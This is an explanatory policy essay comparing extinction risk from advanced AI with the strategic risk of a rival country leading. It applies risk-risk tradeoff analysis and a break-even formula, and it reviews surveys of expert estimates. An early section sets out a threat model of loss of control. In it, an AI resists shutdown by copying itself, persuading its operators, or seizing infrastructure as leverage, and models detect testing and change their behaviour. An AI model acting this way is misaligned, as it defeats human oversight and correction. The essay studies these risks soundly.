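# Weighing the risk of extinction from AI against the risk of losing a geopolitical race

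## The choice between AI safety rules and staying ahead of a rival

Governments that regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have to weigh two dangers against each other. One is extinction-level risk, the chance that advanced AI kills all or nearly all humans, or permanently takes control from them. The other is that a rival country builds the most capable systems first and uses them to its own advantage. A safety rule may lower extinction-level risk but may also slow the country that adopts it while the rival carries on. Most writing on the problem concerns the United States and China, the two countries at the forefront of AI development. Both governments face much the same choice, and every other country bears the consequences of what they decide.

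In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slowing the pace at which companies improve their models. President Trump answered the next day that "whoever wins AI, wins", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that hasty regulation would make the US lose the race to China (Duster, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026).

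### What a regulator can do

Safety rules differ in how much they hold development back. The mildest require developers to test their models and let outsiders check the results. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, joined a coalition that asked the US Senate for binding, government-written standards and mandatory independent audits. Stricter rules delay or block a release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that members of Congress had put forward by December 2026. The bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released.

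A cap on the pace of development goes further, because it restricts work inside the laboratory as well as the finished product. Axios' *First look* (2026) described a plan for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, under which superintelligence would arrive over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to build the capacity for such pacing, at least for AI research done by AI. The most restrictive option is to halt dangerous advances altogether. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed an agreement that would do this by limiting the scale of AI training and restricting some kinds of research, while letting people keep the safe applications they already have.

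These proposals for a cap or a halt are international because a government's orders bind only those under its own law. It can order tests or delay a release on its own authority, but if it caps or halts development alone, it gives up some of its lead, which is the time by which one country's best AI is ahead of its rival's. Analysts usually measure a lead in months. If an American company finishes a model in January and the first Chinese model of equal ability appears in September, the American lead is eight months. If a rule had held the American model back until April and the Chinese developers had kept to their schedule, the lead would have been five months. An agreement prevents this loss only if each side can check that the other is complying, so Scher and colleagues make verification a key part of their proposed agreement.

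### Why advanced AI might cause extinction

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks. A chess program already beats every grandmaster, but it can do nothing else. A superintelligence would have the same margin over people in scientific research, planning, hacking and persuasion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) compares the possible gap between superintelligence and humans to the gap between humans and frogs or fieldmice. Such systems remain hypothetical, but they could quickly follow AI that matches people at most mental tasks, because that AI could do the work of AI researchers and speed up the development of its successors.

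The argument that AI could cause extinction starts with how developers train AI systems. They reward behavior that resembles what they want rather than writing a system's goals line by line, and the reward only approximates what they intend. Capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Even a system that behaves perfectly in training may have learned a different goal, because many goals produce the same behavior there, and the difference may appear only when people use the system elsewhere. Researchers call this the alignment problem. Testing catches some of these failures, but the most advanced models can often detect when they are being tested, and they sometimes change their behavior in response.

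An AI system can achieve almost any goal more easily with more resources and power, and it cannot achieve its goal if people switch it off. A wrong goal is therefore dangerous because it gives the system a reason to resist correction, even if the system is not conscious and bears no one ill will. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with the person in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill but has nothing against ants.

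If the system is also much cleverer than the people overseeing it, its resistance may succeed. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. For example, a system might copy itself onto computers around the world, so that switching off the original wouldn't stop it. It might also persuade its operators not to switch it off, or break into critical infrastructure and use that access to bargain. Humans could go extinct if the system then used up resources they need to live, or acted against them because they might still interfere. On this account, the only chance to stop such a system is before it becomes superintelligent, so a regulator would have to act early and on weaker evidence than regulators are used to.

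Each step of this argument has critics. Some writers expect a sufficiently intelligent system to arrive at sound moral values on its own. Rendall and colleagues reply that philosophers contest this, and that a system might recognize such values without acting on them. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something people cannot yet conceive of. They reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They also cite Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that AI of this kind poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. That seems fair, since the argument rests partly on observed behavior and partly on extrapolation. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believes that no laboratory has solved alignment well enough to go on scaling responsibly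 at maximum speed "for much longer".

### Why a rival's lead might be dangerous

Strategic loss is the harm, short of extinction, that a country suffers when a rival leads in advanced AI. It ranges from lost exports to lost independence. In an intermediate case, a government might give up a disputed island because its rival's AI could shut down the country's ports and power grid within an hour.

That example shows how a country with no defense can be coerced by the threat of attack alone. In a statement on the Paris AI summit, Anthropic wrote that democracies must lead in AI and that authoritarian countries must not use it "to establish global military dominance". The worry that strategists take most seriously is that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. A nuclear-armed country deters attack because some of its submarines and mobile missile launchers would survive a first strike. If a rival's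 AI could find them all, or run a missile defense that let nothing through, the deterrent would be gone. Fearon thinks that countermeasures would defeat such schemes, even those of a superintelligence.

Other fears concern the kind of government that would hold this power. Authoritarian rulers have always depended on police, soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. AI that handled surveillance, censorship and enforcement would make those people less necessary, and a regime might then last indefinitely. "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me," Amodei wrote in an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarized, and he named China as the country most likely to overtake the United States. Reasoning from similar premises, Chhabra (2025) concluded in testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the United States and its allies should keep as large a lead as possible.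 In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic makes the milder argument that the leading countries can shape the rules and norms for everyone else.

Chinese officials can read the Trump administration's stated aim of "global AI dominance" with the same fear and draw the same conclusion about their own lead. Rendall and colleagues also point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator inside the United States.

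Some people worry about both the dangers of AI and losing the lead to a rival. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who urged the United States to compete hard, wrote that "the torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs most mental tasks at least as well as people do.) He also wrote that reliably controlling AI much smarter than humans is "an unsolved technical problem". The Future of Life Institute, which opposes racing, quotes both remarks in its reply to him. Jake Sullivan, in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), recalls working hard as US national security adviser to maintain the American lead, and calls it "deeply irresponsible" for the two countries to race ahead without talking about the dangers. Much of the disagreement is over how large each risk is and how a given rule would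 change it.

### Why the two risks are hard to compare

The usual way to compare uncertain losses is to calculate expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. In an invented example, extinction counts as a loss of 1,000 and a rival's lead as a loss of 50. Their probabilities are 2% and 30% without a safety rule, and 1% and 40% with it. The expected loss is 0.02 × 1,000 + 0.30 × 50 = 35 without the rule and 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.40 × 50 = 30 with it, so the rule is the better choice. Changing only the judgment of how bad a rival's lead would be, from 50 to 150, raises the expected loss to 65 without the rule and 70 with it, which makes the rule the worse choice.

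People often describe extinction from AI as less likely than a rival taking the lead, but extinction would be permanent and would kill everyone, including the rival's population. The harm from a rival's lead would be partial and might be reversible. The United States had the only atomic bombs in 1945, but the Soviet Union had tested its own by 1949. One country's strategic loss may also benefit another, so the government of Brazil or Indonesia could reasonably rank the two dangers differently from the government of the United States.

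Both descriptions are open to dispute. Some experts, including a researcher at Anthropic according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), put the chance of extinction above 10%, which is hard to call "unlikely". Others doubt that there is a race to lose. Rendall and colleagues see little in China's public conduct to suggest that it is rushing to build superintelligence, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports evidence that the race story misreads Chinese priorities. It is also uncertain whether strategic losses could be reversed. If AI can make a dictatorship permanent, the worst of these losses would be as final as extinction, though people would survive them.

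Adding up the two risks separately can miss how they affect each other. If a careful country slows down and a careless one reaches superintelligence first, the careful country loses its lead and may also face a higher risk of extinction, since a loss of control anywhere threatens people everywhere. Aschenbrenner used this point to argue for racing, since a country with a healthy lead can give up some of it to work on safety at the critical moment. But a country may have to neglect safety to gain that lead. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative is to lag behind.

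All these estimates are deeply uncertain, meaning that experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them. A fire insurer doesn't know which house will burn, but it can set a price because it has long records and a settled method. No such records exist for superintelligence. Sullivan notes that some people see AI as a "normal" technology that will take decades to spread, while others expect an explosion of superintelligence within a few years. The first group could therefore see a safety rule as a needless burden, while the second sees the same rule as the last chance to act.

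### The six quantities behind the decision

To make this choice carefully, a government needs an estimate, or at least a defensible range, for each of six things.

1. The effect of the rule on extinction-level risk. What counts is the change the rule brings about. A rule that cuts a 10% risk to 9% does as much as one that cuts a 2% risk to 1%, and a rule that misses the dangerous systems does nothing, however high the risk. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two, well spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the danger.

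2. The cost in lead. Tests that run alongside development may cost a few weeks, while a halt that the rival ignores costs a month of lead for every month it lasts. The starting point matters too, since a three-month delay is trivial for a country two years ahead and may be decisive for one that is four months ahead.

3. The harm of a rival's lead. This depends on what the rival could do with its advantage and would want to do with it, and on how long the advantage would last. Espionage, for one thing, might make it brief.

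4. The relative weight of the losses. Someone has to say how much worse extinction is than living under a rival's domination. More data about AI will not settle that, because it is partly a question of values.

5. Confidence in the numbers. A figure of 5% that rests on decades of records deserves different treatment from a figure of 5% that averages guesses of 0.1% and 9.9%.

6. The rival's response. A rival may use the delay to overtake, keep to its own schedule, or slow down as well, and much depends on how it reads the rule. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, a report in China's state-run Global Times, cites Chinese experts who regard both sides of the American debate as bent on containing China. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, saw signs of an opening for talks between the two governments on loss of control and on moderating the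 speed of development.

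## Risk-risk tradeoff analysis and its break-even test

A rule that protects people from one danger often exposes them to another. Risk-risk tradeoff analysis is the practice of estimating both effects before choosing a policy. Graham and Wiener set out the method in *Risk vs. Risk* (1995). In their terms, the target risk is the danger that regulators want to reduce, and a countervailing risk is a danger that the policy itself creates or increases. For an AI safety rule, the target risk is extinction, and the most discussed countervailing risk is that a rival takes the lead.

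### The comparison with medicine

In *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (1998), Wiener compares regulators with doctors. Iatrogenic harm is harm caused by medical care, such as an allergic reaction to a drug. He cites a Harvard study of more than 30,000 hospital records from New York State, which found that care injured the patient in 3.7% of hospital stays and that about one in seven of those injuries was fatal. Nationwide, that would mean over 150,000 deaths a year, more than from car crashes and workplace accidents combined.

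Doctors accept side effects in exchange for a larger gain, and how much they accept depends on the illness. A surgeon may take grave risks to remove a brain tumor, while a headache cure may not be worth even mild nausea. Wiener infers that whether a risk is acceptable depends on what people would have to give up to avoid it. By this reasoning, neither a 5% chance of extinction nor a 30% chance of falling behind is enough by itself to settle whether a government should adopt a particular safety rule.

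Wiener rejects two common slogans, "first, do no harm" and the opposite advice to ignore side effects and leave them to some other agency. The first would rule out every policy with a side effect, however large its benefits, and the second can produce rules that do more harm than good. Both appear in arguments about AI. An official who opposes any rule that would reduce their country's lead, even slightly, is following "first, do no harm", while a campaigner who asks only whether a rule makes AI safer is ignoring its side effects.

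Wiener also finds it too weak to require only that a rule do more good than harm, since several rival proposals may pass that test. Suppose one rule prevents 100 deaths and causes 40, while another prevents 80 and causes 5. Both pass, but the second saves 75 lives on balance and the first only 60. Wiener would choose the policy with the largest net benefit, meaning the reduction in the target risk minus both the increase in countervailing risks and the policy's cost to society.

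Those costs are separate from side effects. A hospital with unlimited money could treat everyone, but some patients would still have allergic reactions. Similarly, a government could reimburse every laboratory for the cost of a pause, but the rival would still gain on them.

Because of the medical comparison, Wiener also distrusts the motto "better safe than sorry". Regulators often make deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the target risk, which can make people less safe if the resulting stricter rule causes a larger harm elsewhere. He prefers that analysts treat the risks on both sides evenhandedly. In the AI debate, it is easy to pair a worst-case view of loss of control with a relaxed view of the rival, or the reverse.

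### Four types of tradeoff

Graham and Wiener sort countervailing risks into four types, based on whether the new harm is of the same kind as the old one and whether it falls on the same people. Esty calls this typology useful in *What's the Risk in Risk?*, a 1996 review of their book.

A risk offset occurs when a measure meant to reduce a risk creates the same kind of harm for the same people. Surgery on the carotid artery, which carries blood to the brain, prevents many strokes but also causes some. A unilateral pause in AI development could also create a risk offset. If the most advanced work moves to a less careful developer abroad, some of the extinction-level risk that the pause removed comes back, and it threatens the same people because extinction would reach everyone wherever it started. More generally, firms may respond to overregulation by shifting their activity to less-regulated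 jurisdictions (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026, *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*).

A risk substitution occurs when reducing one risk raises the risk of a different harm to the same people. Chlorine in drinking water kills microbes but may cause cancer, so a town that uses less of it lowers its residents' risk of cancer and raises their risk of infection. The rival's lead is a risk substitution because citizens of the country that adopts the safety rule face less danger of extinction and more danger of strategic loss.

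A risk transfer shifts the risk of a harm from one group of people to another. Rascoff and Revesz, in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002), give the example of recycling lead batteries, which may merely move the danger of lead poisoning to smelter workers and their neighbors. A country cannot shift its risk of extinction to other countries, but it can delay that risk. A pause that delayed superintelligence by thirty years without making it safer would move the danger from many of today's adults to people not yet born.

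A risk transformation changes both the harm and the people who suffer it. Fuel-economy standards reduce pollution, but they also encourage manufacturers to build smaller cars, which protect their occupants less well in a crash. Similarly, an American AI rule that let China take the lead might expose people in Taiwan or the Philippines to coercion, though they had no vote on the rule.

The type of tradeoff determines what an analyst needs to know. An offset is the easiest to analyze because both effects are in the same unit, so the analyst can subtract one from the other. For a substitution, the analyst must judge how bad one harm is relative to another. For a transfer, the analyst must judge whether it is fair to move a danger from one group to another. A transformation requires both judgments.

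The types also help explain why officials overlook side effects. According to Rascoff and Revesz, a new kind of harm is often another agency's responsibility. Esty, drawing on the book, adds that people outside the regulator's jurisdiction have no voice in the decision and that recent, visible disasters attract more attention than slow ones. An AI regulator responsible for preventing accidents would have little reason to count lost months of lead over a rival, and a defense ministry responsible for keeping that lead would have little reason to count the risk of losing control of AI.

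### Criteria for comparing unlike risks

Wiener's article brings in six considerations for weighing a target risk against a countervailing one:

- The probability of each harm.
- The number of people exposed to it.
- The certainty of the estimates.
- The kind of harm. In research that Wiener cites, people preferred death from an injury to death from cancer by a factor of about two, even when the two were equally probable.
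- The distribution of the harm, including whether the people at risk chose it and had any say. Some of the adults whom airbags saved had chosen not to wear seat belts, while the children whom airbags killed had no choice.
- The timing. An early death costs more years of life than a late one.

These considerations point in different directions when extinction is weighed against strategic loss. They have no fixed weights, so two careful people can go through them and disagree. Wiener thinks people should still make the comparison, because every decision implies one: "Not to compare is to compare arbitrarily."

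### Risk-superior options

Sometimes a better policy removes the need to trade one risk for another. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 people and killed 32 children by 1997, according to US government figures that Wiener cites. Regulators could make the bags less powerful, which would spare some children but save fewer adults. A "smart" airbag that adjusted to the passenger could spare more children and save more adults. Graham and Wiener call a policy risk-superior if it lowers the target risk without raising another risk, or lowers both.

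An older example is Joseph Lister's development of antiseptics in the 1860s, when infection killed many patients after amputations. He reported that deaths from infection in one hospital fell from 45% of amputations to 15%, which reduced the risk that surgeons had to weigh against the injury. A tradeoff remained because the antiseptics also damaged patients' tissue, and Lister spent two decades looking for gentler ones. Protecting advanced AI models from theft is a plausible candidate for a similar measure, since it could slow both a rival and a reckless user.

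### What US guidance requires

American agencies already have instructions to look for side effects. Wiener helped draft a provision of Executive Order 12866 of 1993 under which they must count the harm that a major rule may do to health, safety and the natural environment. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews regulations for the president, explains how to do the analysis in Circular A-4. Under the 2003 version, agencies should look beyond a rule's direct effects to any important countervailing risks and ancillary benefits (favorable side effects). When agencies cannot put a value on an effect, OMB suggests a break-even analysis, in which they work out how large the effect would have to be to cancel the rule's net benefit.

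The 2003 version of Circular A-4 is in force again. OMB replaced it in November 2023, then rescinded the replacement and reinstated the 2003 text in February 2025 (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). The White House still required cost-benefit analysis in November 2026, when *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, 2026) relayed a proposal to exempt some rules.

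In practice the requirement has become weaker. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* describes a presidential order that in effect replaces the comparison of benefits and costs with a narrower one of costs and cost savings. An October 2025 OMB memo also drops the analysis for rules that agencies consider plainly unlawful. The circular has never bound Congress, which can pass an AI law without such a study. A new AI regulator in the Commerce Department would normally have to follow the circular, although OMB wrote it mainly with matters such as pollution and accidents in mind.

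### The break-even test

A break-even analysis suits the AI case well, because the badness of a rival's lead is the quantity on which people are least likely to agree. The test needs five symbols:

- q is the chance that the rival leads.
- h is the chance of extinction if the home country leads.
- v is the chance of extinction if the rival leads.
- X is the loss from extinction.
- G is the strategic loss.

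The expected loss is then

(1 − q)hX + q[vX + (1 − v)G]

The first part covers the futures in which the home country leads, which have a probability of 1 − q. Everyone dies in a fraction h of them. The second part covers the futures in which the rival leads. Everyone dies in a fraction v of those, and in the rest people survive but suffer the strategic loss. A safety rule lowers h and may raise q.

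The numbers below are purely illustrative. X is 1 and G is 0.1, which makes life under a rival's lead one tenth as bad as extinction.

| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rival leads (q) | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of extinction if the home country leads (h) | 10% | 6% |
| Chance of extinction if the rival leads (v) | 15% | 15% |
| Overall chance of extinction | 11% | 8.7% |
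| Chance of surviving under the rival's lead | 17% | 25.5% |
| Expected loss | 0.127 | 0.1125 |

On these numbers, the rule helps, lowering the expected loss by 0.0145. This figure combines three effects. If q stayed at 20%, the cut in h would lower the overall chance of extinction by 3.2 percentage points, reducing the expected loss by 0.032. The offset adds back 0.009, because the rule also moves 10 points of probability from a leader with a 6% chance of causing extinction to one with a 15% chance. The substitution is the 8.5-point increase in the chance of living under the rival's lead, which adds 0.0085 to the expected loss at G = 0.1.

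The break-even value of G is the value at which the two policies are equally good. The rule reduces the chance of extinction by 0.023 and increases the chance of surviving under the rival's lead by 0.085. Its benefit and harm are equal when 0.085G = 0.023, which gives G ≈ 0.27. In general, the break-even value is the fall in the overall chance of extinction divided by the rise in the chance of surviving under a rival's lead.

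Someone should therefore favor this rule if they think a rival's lead would be less than about 27% as bad as extinction, and oppose it if they think it would be worse than that. They don't need an exact figure. A person who is unsure whether it is 2% or 20% can still decide, and two people whose estimates differ by a factor of ten may support the same policy.

The formula simplifies a good deal by assuming that one country or the other clearly leads, and that the home country loses nothing if it leads and avoids extinction. Anyone, American or not, who also fears an American lead can add a second strategic loss for that outcome. A Chinese analyst can use the formula unchanged, with China as the home country.

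### Which inputs matter most

In the next table, one input at a time is halved and then raised by 50% from its original value. The middle column shows how much the rule lowers the expected loss.

| Change to the example | Benefit of the rule | Break-even G |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0145 | 0.27 |
| Rule cuts h by 2 points instead of 4 | 0.0005 | 0.11 |
| Rule cuts h by 6 points | 0.0285 | 0.44 |
| Rule raises q by 5 points instead of 10 | 0.0233 | 0.65 |
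| Rule raises q by 15 points | 0.0058 | 0.15 |
| v is 7.5% instead of 15% | 0.0213 | 0.33 |
| v is 22.5% | 0.0078 | 0.20 |
| G is 0.05 instead of 0.1 | 0.0188 | 0.27 |
| G is 0.15 | 0.0103 | 0.27 |

The cut in h affects the benefit most. If the rule is half as effective as its designers hope, almost none of the benefit remains, so evidence about how well safety rules work is very valuable. The effect on q comes second, but it can move the break-even value the most. A rule that lowers q by only 5 points would be worth adopting even for someone who considers a rival's lead 60% as bad as extinction.

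G seems to matter least partly because the table varies every input by the same proportion. A modest error in G does have little effect, but people's views of G differ by much more than half. The rule lowers the expected loss by 0.022 at G = 0.01 and raises it by almost as much at G = 0.5, so the choice of G can reverse the conclusion.

The same method gives a break-even value for the other inputs. With G at 0.1, the rule stops being worthwhile if it raises q above about 38%, or if it fails to bring h below about 8.1%. It may be easier to argue about whether an input crosses its threshold than about its exact value. An intelligence agency that couldn't say whether q would be 28% or 33% might still be confident that q would stay below 38%.

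### When the rule also changes the rival's risk

So far v has stayed at 15%, but a safety rule at home may change how carefully the rival works. The rival might copy the tests, use the safety research that the rule produces, or slow down because it feels less pressed. If v falls to 10%, the expected loss with the rule drops to 0.099, and the break-even G rises from 0.27 to 0.38.

The rival might instead cut corners because it sees a chance to overtake. If v rises to 20%, the expected loss with the rule is 0.126, barely below the 0.127 without it, and the break-even G falls to 0.11. If v exceeds about 22.7%, the rule increases the overall chance of extinction, so it fails even for someone who gives strategic loss no weight.

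If the rival is the more careful developer, so that v is lower than h even with the rule in place, the rule can also reduce the chance of extinction by shifting the lead toward the rival. The home country would still have to weigh its strategic loss against that gain.

### Counting side benefits as well as side harms

In the best-known criticism of the method, Rascoff and Revesz argue that people who practice risk tradeoff analysis look for side harms and neglect side benefits, which biases their results against regulation. They point to limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, which were meant to clean the air but also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. An analyst who looked only for countervailing risks would not count the lives saved.

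They trace the method's one-sidedness to politics. They say it developed alongside cost-benefit analysis in two periods of hostility to regulation, after Ronald Reagan's election in 1980 and after the Republican victories of 1994, and stayed one-sided when judges and scholars with other political views adopted it.

Graham and Wiener acknowledged that a rule can also reduce risks it doesn't target, which they called coincident risk reductions, but they expected these to be rarer than countervailing risks. They reasoned that well-organized groups persuade regulators to shift dangers onto people who have no voice in the decision. Rascoff and Revesz answer that this could at most apply where a danger moves to different people, as in a transfer or a transformation. The two main tradeoffs in the AI case are an offset and a substitution, so the argument gives no reason to expect few side benefits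 there.

Rascoff and Revesz propose parity as the remedy. An analyst who follows a chain of causes three steps to find a harm should go equally far to find a benefit. This corrects how people have used the method without changing its logic, since a full analysis counts both harms and benefits. Graham himself ran OMB's regulatory review office when it issued the 2003 circular, which lists ancillary benefits next to countervailing risks.

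An AI safety rule could have several side benefits. Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), describes ordinary failures of AI systems, including crashes, systems that work in one setting but fail badly in another, and discrimination against protected groups. Testing and audits meant for catastrophic risks might also catch some of these failures. Rules against dangerous capabilities could make it harder for criminals to use AI in cyberattacks, and better security could keep a rival from stealing models. Preventing theft belongs in the formula as a smaller rise in q, so adding it as a separate benefit would count it twice.

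Benefits that do not work through q, h or v need their own term. If they were worth 0.005 in the example, they would raise the break-even G from 0.27 to 0.33. Other side effects need the same treatment. If a rule delayed new medicines or other useful products, causing a loss of 0.005, it would lower the break-even G from 0.27 to 0.21.

Such terms are hard to estimate, and the errors may be systematic. Kaminski warns that risk regulation works best on problems that are easy to quantify and poorly on the rest. A regulator may have precise figures for what an audit costs a company but none for the discrimination it prevents. If the analysis includes only quantified effects, the break-even G will be too low, and the rule will look worse than it is.

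## How much a safety rule lowers the chance of extinction

The break-even test uses the change in the chance of extinction from AI when a government adopts a particular rule. Public debate usually concerns the total chance. Someone who puts the total at 50% may see no point in mandatory audits because they think only a worldwide halt would help, while someone who puts it at 2% may support the audits because they expect them to halve the danger.

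The total risk of extinction limits how much a safety rule can reduce it. The total also matters if a rule removes a roughly constant share of the risk. A rule that removes one fifth lowers a 10% risk by 2 percentage points, but a 0.5% risk by only 0.1 points.

Pollsters tend to ask about the total risk of catastrophe from AI. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a 2026 survey of national security leaders by the Institute for Security and Technology, 61% put the chance of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for US leadership in AI. That doesn't settle which rule respondents should support, because a rule that slowed American developers might leave a catastrophe just as likely.

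### What researchers and forecasters estimate

The largest survey on the total risk is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in 2025. In October 2023 they wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. They reached 18,459 working addresses and got 2,778 responses (15%). To avoid attracting mainly people with strong views, they described the survey only vaguely in the invitation and offered $50 for taking part.

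They asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to extinction-level risk as defined here. Each person who got the question saw one of three versions.

| Cause and period in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
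| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Depending on the version, 41% to 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. A government that trusted every respondent equally should use the mean, because expected loss depends on the average probability.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament that compared experts with superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events over short periods. The 169 participants made forecasts and tried to persuade one another over several months. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

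The institute now runs a standing panel, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. It began with 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The newest risk forecasts, in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, date from May and June 2026. They concern a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities:

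| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures measure the chance of disasters that kill many people, including one that killed a billion even if everyone else recovered. They exclude a permanent AI takeover that killed few people, so they can't be read as estimates of extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 the average forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with about 3 percentage points of that from AI.

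### Statements by laboratory staff in 2026

Several people at the leading laboratories gave higher figures in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8 and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years (VandeHei and Allen, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger considers the current risk low, and his figure assumes a future without proper safeguards (Maxwell, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, 2026).

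Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also gave an estimate of at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high" (*AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, The Jerusalem Post). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) includes two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the chance of extinction at about 50% without naming a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026).

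These people know about models that the public has not seen. Critics reply that the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that suits them. That charge fits Coxon poorly because he had just resigned. A more general problem is that worried employees are more likely to speak up than unworried ones, so their posts are a poor guide to what the average employee thinks.

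Williams's figure comes closest to what a regulator needs, because it depends on policy. But to know how much he thinks regulation would lower the risk, a regulator would also need his estimate for a world with regulation.

### Why the answers differ by orders of magnitude

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, considers it effectively zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) attributes part of the gap to many skilled AI researchers having had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts. Experts also fall into two camps. Some see AI as a controllable tool whose faults people will find and fix, while others see it as an agent that might escape control and expect it to resist correction.

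Multiplying probabilities widens the gap between people's estimates. Extinction requires several things to go wrong in sequence. For example, someone builds superintelligence, it has a harmful goal, nobody notices, it escapes control and it kills everyone. A person who gives each of these five steps a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets a 59% chance of extinction, while a person who gives each step 20% gets 0.03%, almost 2,000 times lower.

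The wording of a question also has a large effect on people's estimates. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median estimate was higher for extinction through loss of control than for extinction through AI advances of any kind, although the first is part of the second and cannot be more probable. Perhaps people find a danger more likely when the question includes a mechanism. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some very unlikely events.

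Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to the audience of a Harvard event on the subject, and the mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the mean among AI researchers. People who already worry about extinction are more likely to attend such an event. The audience also answered more than two years after the researchers did, when AI had become much more capable.

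The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* used an open question to ask more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, and concluded that the existential threat did not dominate their concerns. This is compatible with a median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction, because someone can hold that estimate and still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening.

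Forecasters normally settle such disputes by checking who has been right before. They can't do this for extinction, because it can happen only once and nobody would be left to check the forecasts. Shorter-term questions are a weak substitute. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had answers by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute still treats it as an open question whether good medium-term forecasters hold different views on long-term risk.

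AI researchers have underestimated the speed of progress. In 2023 their combined forecast gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. AI solved one within three, as Smith notes in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026). This faster progress leaves less time to prepare than they expected, though it doesn't show that they also underestimated the danger.

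In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 skeptical and concerned forecasters discussed their disagreement at length, but their estimates barely moved. The two groups were about 20 percentage points apart. Even the answer to the most informative question they could expect to resolve in the near term would have narrowed that gap by only about one point.

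### Estimating the effect of a rule

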